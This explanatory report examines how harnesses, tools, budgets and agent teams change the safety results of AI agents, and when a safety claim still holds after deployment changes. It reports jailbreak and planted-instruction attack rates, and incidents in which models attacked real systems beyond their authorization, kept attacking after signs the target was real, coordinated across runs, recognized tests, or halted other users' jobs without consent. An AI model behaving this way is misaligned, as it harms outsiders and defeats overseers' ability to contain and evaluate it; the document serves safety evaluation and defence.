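The DrugAgent harness raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful replies to undisguised requests from 2% to 72%. GPT-6 Luna, the newest model, gave harmful replies to at most 4% of undisguised requests in any harness. But the PAIR jailbreak succeeded on 8% to 30% of requests to Luna in the harnesses, compared with 2% without a harness.

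The harness also changed which model looked safer. Without a harness, GPT-5.5 was far safer than GPT-5.2 against PAIR attacks. In CACTUS it was less safe, with 60% of the attacks succeeding compared with 36% for GPT-5.2. The safety ranking of the harnesses also changed with the type of request, as DrugAgent was the least safe for undisguised requests to GPT-5.5 but the safest against PAIR.

PAIR's 2% success rate against the bare GPT-5.5 is suspiciously low, because the past-tense version succeeded on 26% of the same requests. An attacker would use whichever method worked better, so moving GPT-5.5 into CACTUS raises the attacker's success rate from 26% to 60%. That increase is large, but much smaller than PAIR alone suggests. Lee and colleagues ran PAIR only once in each configuration because of its cost, so they can't tell how much its results vary.

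An effect can even change direction depending on how harmful replies are counted. On the past-tense requests, STELLA lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's average rate of harmful replies from 26.7% to 22.7%, but the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in three tries rose from 36% to 40%. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try again.

More scientific ability didn't necessarily bring more harm. STELLA raised GPT-5.2's score on 50 difficult science questions from 62% to 76% and left its rate of harmful replies to undisguised requests at 2%. DrugAgent lowered the science score to 28%, so some of the DrugAgent replies judged harmful may have contained chemical errors. The judges were language models, and no chemist checked the answers. GPT-6 Luna rarely gave a harmful answer in DrugAgent, but it openly refused only 8.7% of the undisguised requests, down from 46%. If it failed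 to help because it made mistakes, a more capable model might succeed.

Lee and colleagues tested which part of a harness was responsible. In STELLA, GPT-5.5's result against PAIR was 54% with the full harness, 52% without external tools, and 56% without memory. In Biomni, it was 56% with the full harness and 60% without tools. The tools therefore don't appear to be the main cause. That leaves the harness's instructions and how it organizes the work, which the experiment didn't separate.

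### Attacks hidden in ordinary work

An agent can also cause harm when its user is honest. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 128 simulated workflows. In each one, the user sends three messages about a legitimate job, and an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent will read. For example, a setup guide might contain an instruction to weaken a security setting, or a web page might contain one to send out private data. The workflows cover setting up the harness, adding extensions, routine work, stored memory, consequential actions such as payments, and recovery from an earlier attack.

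Four models ran in three harnesses, OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran only in OpenClaw, which makes 14 configurations. Each ran every workflow three times. Attacks succeeded in 12.6% of runs in the safest configuration and 80.9% in the least safe. The percentages for the four models that ran in every harness were:

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
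| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0 | 65.4 | 37.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 | 12.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 55.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 14.8 | 26.8 |

Of the four models, GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 were practically tied in OpenClaw but 42 points apart in Hermes. Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes made DeepSeek less safe and the other three models safer.

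An agent can avoid attacks by doing less work. This may explain part of DeepSeek's improvement in Nanobot, where its completion rate fell from 94.5% to 80.0%. It doesn't explain GLM-5.2's result, because GLM-5.2 completed the user's job in 95.3% of runs in OpenClaw and 92.9% in Nanobot. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, which covers 210 tasks and ten harness configurations, likewise reports that completing a task is a poor guide to completing it safely.

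Recognizing an attack wasn't enough to stop it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 54.7%, so both happened in at least 46.9% of runs. Bai and colleagues describe one workflow in which GLM-5.2 released newly replaced passwords or keys in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. They suggest that harnesses differ in how clearly they show the model where a text came from and what the user has authorized, though they didn't test this by changing only that feature.

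A language model, GPT-5.4, judged the runs. Its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded matched a fixed set of rules in 89.7% of 360 cases. Errors of that size could reverse the order of two models a few points apart, but they can't plausibly explain a 42-point difference.

### Harnesses that add safety

Developers can also use the harness to make a model safer. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for improving such a harness automatically. The method can edit four parts of the harness: general instructions, a list of safety rules, a memory of past failures, and a policy that can block tool calls.

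Qu and colleagues started with a simple harness, which they call the seed, and ran DeepSeek V3.2 in it on 15 tasks, each with no attack and with five types of attack. GPT-5.5 examined the failures, decided which part of the harness was responsible and proposed a change. The method kept the change only if safety improved and the agent's usefulness didn't decline. This process ran for 20 rounds, and the last successful change came in round 17. The researchers then tested the harness on 185 other tasks from the same benchmark and on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark of harmful requests.

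| Result with DeepSeek V3.2 | No defense | Seed | Final harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 34.6% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe behavior without an attack | 42.9% | 25.7% | 19.8% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 38.7% | 33.5% | 47.6% |
| Harm score on AgentHarm | 51.9% | 19.8% | 9.8% |

The seed achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction in successful attacks, so the automatic changes mattered more for restoring usefulness. Usefulness is worth measuring because a harness can reduce successful attacks by keeping the agent from completing its tasks. SafeHarness, an earlier defense, cut the success rate of tool-tampering attacks from 38.1% to 4.9%, but the agent completed only 14.1% of its tasks under those attacks, about half as many as with no defense.

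GPT-5.5 both proposed the changes and judged the results on the first benchmark, so the harness may have adapted to its judgments. The improvement on AgentHarm, where GPT-4o was the judge, makes this less of a concern. The definition of safe behavior also depends on the benchmark. When a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app, the method learned a rule that the agent may recommend apps but must leave the installation to the user. The benchmark counts this as safer, but a user who wanted the app installed might disagree.

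Qu and colleagues then tested the finished harness, unchanged, with Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. They report that it improved safety overall compared with no defense, with a similar balance between safety and usefulness. This is encouraging, but no defense is a weak baseline, given how much the seed alone did for DeepSeek. A developer could reasonably expect the harness to give another model some protection, but not to reproduce the 5.5% figure. The policy that blocks tool calls is probably the part most likely to carry over, since the instructions and memory work only if the model follows them. *SafeEvolve* (2026) argues that changing only the harness is not enough, and improves the model and the harness together.

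### What the tests leave out

Gringras tested prejudice, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, but not deception, scheming against the developer, or help with weapons of mass destruction. The results don't show whether a harness changes those behaviors more or less than the ones tested. Lee and colleagues tested dangerous requests, but only in chemistry and on one developer's models. Bai and colleagues simulated every payment, message and website, and models might behave differently with real ones because, as Gringras points out, they increasingly notice when they are in a test.

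The scores also treat all failures alike. A configuration that leaks a harmless file in ten runs scores worse than one that wipes a company's records in a single run. Some of the most serious behavior may appear only in situations nobody planned. The model that tried to get into the AI Security Institute's evaluation systems did so during a task the institute had accidentally made impossible.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns rare behavior. Each HarnessRisk configuration had 384 runs. If a harmful action never occurred in 384 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.8%, or about 800 times a day for a product that handles 100,000 tasks daily. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs repeat the same 128 workflows, so they are not fully independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a harness doubles the rate of a harmful action from 1 in 10,000 runs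 to 2 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 235,000 runs in each harness. The total for both harnesses would be nearly eight times the number of runs in Gringras's study.

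## Judging whether a safety result still holds in a new deployment

A developer can't run hundreds of thousands of new safety tests every time it changes an agent's tools or harness, so it needs to know which earlier results the change affects. That depends on why the agent did no harm in the test. The agent may have been unable to do harm, it may have tended not to, or something in its environment may have prevented it from doing so.

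### What a safety claim rests on

A claim that a coding agent can't do something, such as break into a company's network with 5 million tokens, rests on a thorough search for the model's best performance. A new tool, a better harness, network access or a larger budget can each undermine that claim. Since AISI's agents needed at least 10 million tokens for some hacking tasks, a limit established at 5 million may not hold at 50 million. A finding that an agent has done something harmful is more durable, because extra resources rarely make it unable to do it again.

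A propensity claim is a claim that the agent could do the harm but seldom does. Whether it holds depends on the harness, the instructions, the presence of other agents, and whether the consequences are real or simulated. For example, GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable to planted instructions in one harness as in another. A larger budget also matters because it allows longer runs, which give the agent more chances to get stuck and try something reckless.

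A containment claim is a claim that the environment would stop the harm whatever the model tried. For example, the machine may have no network connection, or the agent's account may lack permission to delete a database. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A new tool can bypass barriers like these, and a more capable agent may find a way through them.

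| Change | Inability | Propensity | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools | Retest | Retest | Check whether a tool bypasses the barrier |
| Larger budget | Retest | Retest on long runs | Test for escapes |
| Network access | Retest | Retest with hostile web pages | Drop claims based on isolation |
| New harness | Retest | Retest | Check the new permissions |
| Other agents | Retest | Retest the whole group | Check what the others are allowed to do |
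| Real consequences | Keep if real targets are as well defended | Look for signs that the model recognized the test | Keep if the barrier is the same |

A safety score can depend on both the model and the tools it uses. Bisconti and colleagues tested nine models on 157 sequences of office tasks, many of which begin with harmless edits and later include a risky request. The test counts a failure only if the agent leaves a file in an unsafe state. Attacks succeeded 44.4% of the time overall. Among the nine models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, 92.9%. When GPT-5.3 ran in Codex, the rate was only 3.8%, but the agent also did less of the harmless work. Some of its apparent caution may therefore have been difficulty with the tools, and tools that worked better on the same files could remove that protection.

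### When evaluators are wrong about the surroundings

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a containment failure during hacking exercises built by an outside company. Four Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. The models attacked real systems in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and gained unauthorized access in all four incidents.

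The error refuted the claim that the exercises couldn't harm outsiders. That claim depended heavily on isolation, because the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products. The error also means that a score from such an exercise can't support a claim about what the model can do offline.

The incidents also undermined propensity claims. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior this severe, and had never included a hacking exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and had no intended solution within its scope.

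In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It changed that assessment after further analysis, which included editing the evidence in saved transcripts and rerunning the models from those points. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. An internal research model had stopped when it realized that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

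Opus 4.7's behavior contradicts the claim that the model attacks only simulated targets, and the results for the other two models give such a claim little support. Opus 4.7's beliefs about its authorization affected its behavior more than whether it thought the target was real, so a test that varied only the target's realism would have missed the main cause.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

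Evaluators still shouldn't dismiss such results. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied a separate incident in AISI's own tests in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In their simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior in a test the model has recognized is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real.

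The incidents also show that a barrier may depend on the model's honesty. Anthropic checked whether its current monitoring would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth, and found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real systems were involved. A developer who counts such a monitor as containment is partly relying on the model's propensities.

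### Making a test resemble deployment

Realistic tests can be dangerous. In the AISI incident, the evaluators had deliberately given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests afterwards. Before resuming, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and reassessed the design of its tests.

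Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested it in a simulation where language models played the outside world, so none of its actions could reach a real system. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI had found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on average and still get worse in one kind of situation.

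Simulations are useful only if the model behaves in them as it would in deployment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a simulation to test whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They began with Petri, a testing tool in which a second language model writes the user's messages and the tools' output. They found that its conversations were often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. So they inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to its model and built a harness with similar tools and similar handling of long conversations.

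To check the result, the researchers collected records of their own staff's work in Claude Code, summarized the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to be a test. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A company with records of its own agent's work could check its tests the same way.

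The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognize, and models could still tell them from real work, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. A better harness can't fully solve this problem, because the task itself raises suspicion. But if the deployed model will face equally sensitive tasks, it may be just as suspicious there, and the test could still be representative.

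Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but every case that people reviewed was a false alarm. This is some evidence that these models don't tend to sabotage research in a harness like Claude Code. It doesn't rule out that a model would sabotage research only when confident it wouldn't be caught, and the scenarios didn't include teams of agents.

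### When the surroundings include other agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine running the same Claude model. The team had a project manager, which divided the work, and eight programmers.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases caught. They ran most combinations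 of model and team design about 30 times.

The second task was to recommend news articles when the most viewed ones were mostly misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored on safety than the single agent.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |
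| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview had the largest loss on one task and the smallest on the other, so a developer can't measure the effect of teamwork once and subtract it from later single-agent scores.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher on safety than teams. The difference fell to 3.9 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. But a language model labeled these behaviors after learning how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels. The explanation was also much weaker for the news task.

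The experiments with team design are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the teams directly. Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The most reliable change combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program. Teams with both scored 31.8 points higher on sepsis than the ordinary team. A company that had tested a single agent would still get a very different program from a team, even if the ordinary teams were also following an instruction when they saved money by treating fewer people.

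Agents that serve different people create other problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. They compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team of agents, one for each user, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

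With the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30% as a team that could exchange messages, and 7% as a team that couldn't. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 32%, 12% and 2%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

Some agents also interfered with one another. On average, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. These counts depend on another model's judgment of consent, which nobody checked against human judgments. A test with one user can't reveal this tendency, because it has no other users' jobs to stop.

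In the group orders and bookings, the harness caused some of the failures. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that finalized the order, but the request had reached that agent's input in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% without the rule. The rule addressed late messages, but the clinic teams needed different instructions, so a safeguard that works for one group of agents may do little for another.

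Other agents can weaken inability and containment claims too. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attackers combined individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither model could do reliably alone. Test runs that are meant to be separate may also interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that in AISI's incident, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

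### Official and company rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should test them with a harness and tools equivalent to those they expect in use. Developers must also update their safety reports when they have reason to think that their case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include access to additional tools, more computing power per task, and a material change in how products use the model.

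The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also covers a significant change in the deployment of an existing model if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably fit.

Both documents recognize that a safety result can stop holding even if the model doesn't change. But they leave it to the developer to judge which changes are significant, and small changes can matter. For example, Anthropic's tests initially missed the effect of one line added to Claude Code's prompt. A developer could leave less to judgment by listing, alongside each result, the changes that would invalidate it.

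### A coding assistant goes online

Suppose a company tested a coding assistant offline with a budget of 5 million tokens per task. It now plans to add web access and raise the budget to 50 million, while keeping the same model. The table covers seven invented results from the offline test.

| Result of the offline test | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can exploit a simple published flaw | Kept | More resources won't remove the ability |
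| It can't complete a long network attack (no successes in 100 attempts) | Retested | Both changes could help it succeed |
| It can't send a customer's code to outsiders | Dropped | The claim rested on having no network |
| It can't change files outside the project folder | Kept, after a check | The account's permissions are the same |
| It obeys instructions hidden in project files in 2% of runs | Retested | Strangers can now plant instructions on web pages |
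| It stops and reports when a task is impossible | Retested | It has more time and more ways around an obstacle |
| A person reviews every command and stops dangerous ones | Retested | The person may face ten times as many commands |

If the company allowed connections only to approved websites, it could replace the dropped claim with a narrower one. It would have to test the narrower claim too, because a website that lets the agent download code may also let it upload some. The check on file permissions is quick but necessary, since the new web tool might run under a different account with wider access.

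The company should include some impossible tasks that can be solved only by breaking a rule, as Anthropic now does. It should run them on a simulated web, because an agent that breaks a rule on the real web could harm strangers. It could then use Souly and colleagues' method to check whether the agent can tell from the simulated web that it is being tested.

The company should test both changes together, since it will release them together. If the results get worse, it can test web access and the larger budget separately to find the cause. Testing them only separately would be risky because an agent might need both the information on the web and the time to use it.

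### How many configurations to test

A company with three models, four harnesses, three sets of tools and two budgets has 72 configurations. Testing each one on 100 hacking tasks, with five attempts per task, would cost $5,000 per configuration and $360,000 in total, at the average of $10 per attempt that AISI reported for long runs. That would cover only one kind of risk. Groups of agents are harder to test. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, so 20 repetitions would use about 68 billion.

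Testing a few configurations at random takes much less work but can easily miss a problem. If 7 of the 72 configurations are dangerous, a random sample of six has about a 53% chance of including none of them. If only one is dangerous, the chance of missing it is 92%.

The company can do better by fully testing the configurations its customers use most and those in which a failure would do the most damage, and giving the rest a short screening test. A harmful action that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 runs. Even configurations that seem safer need screening, because models and harnesses interact, and the configuration with the fewest tools isn't always the safest.

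Containment is often the easiest safety claim to recheck. Before every run, a short program can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it succeeds. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended, so such a check would probably have prevented them. For severe harms that are too rare to measure, a barrier that someone checks regularly is better protection than a low failure rate in a small test.

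The company also has to keep examining records after release, including those from configurations it considers safe. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these included an incident from January 2026 that Anthropic didn't discover until August.
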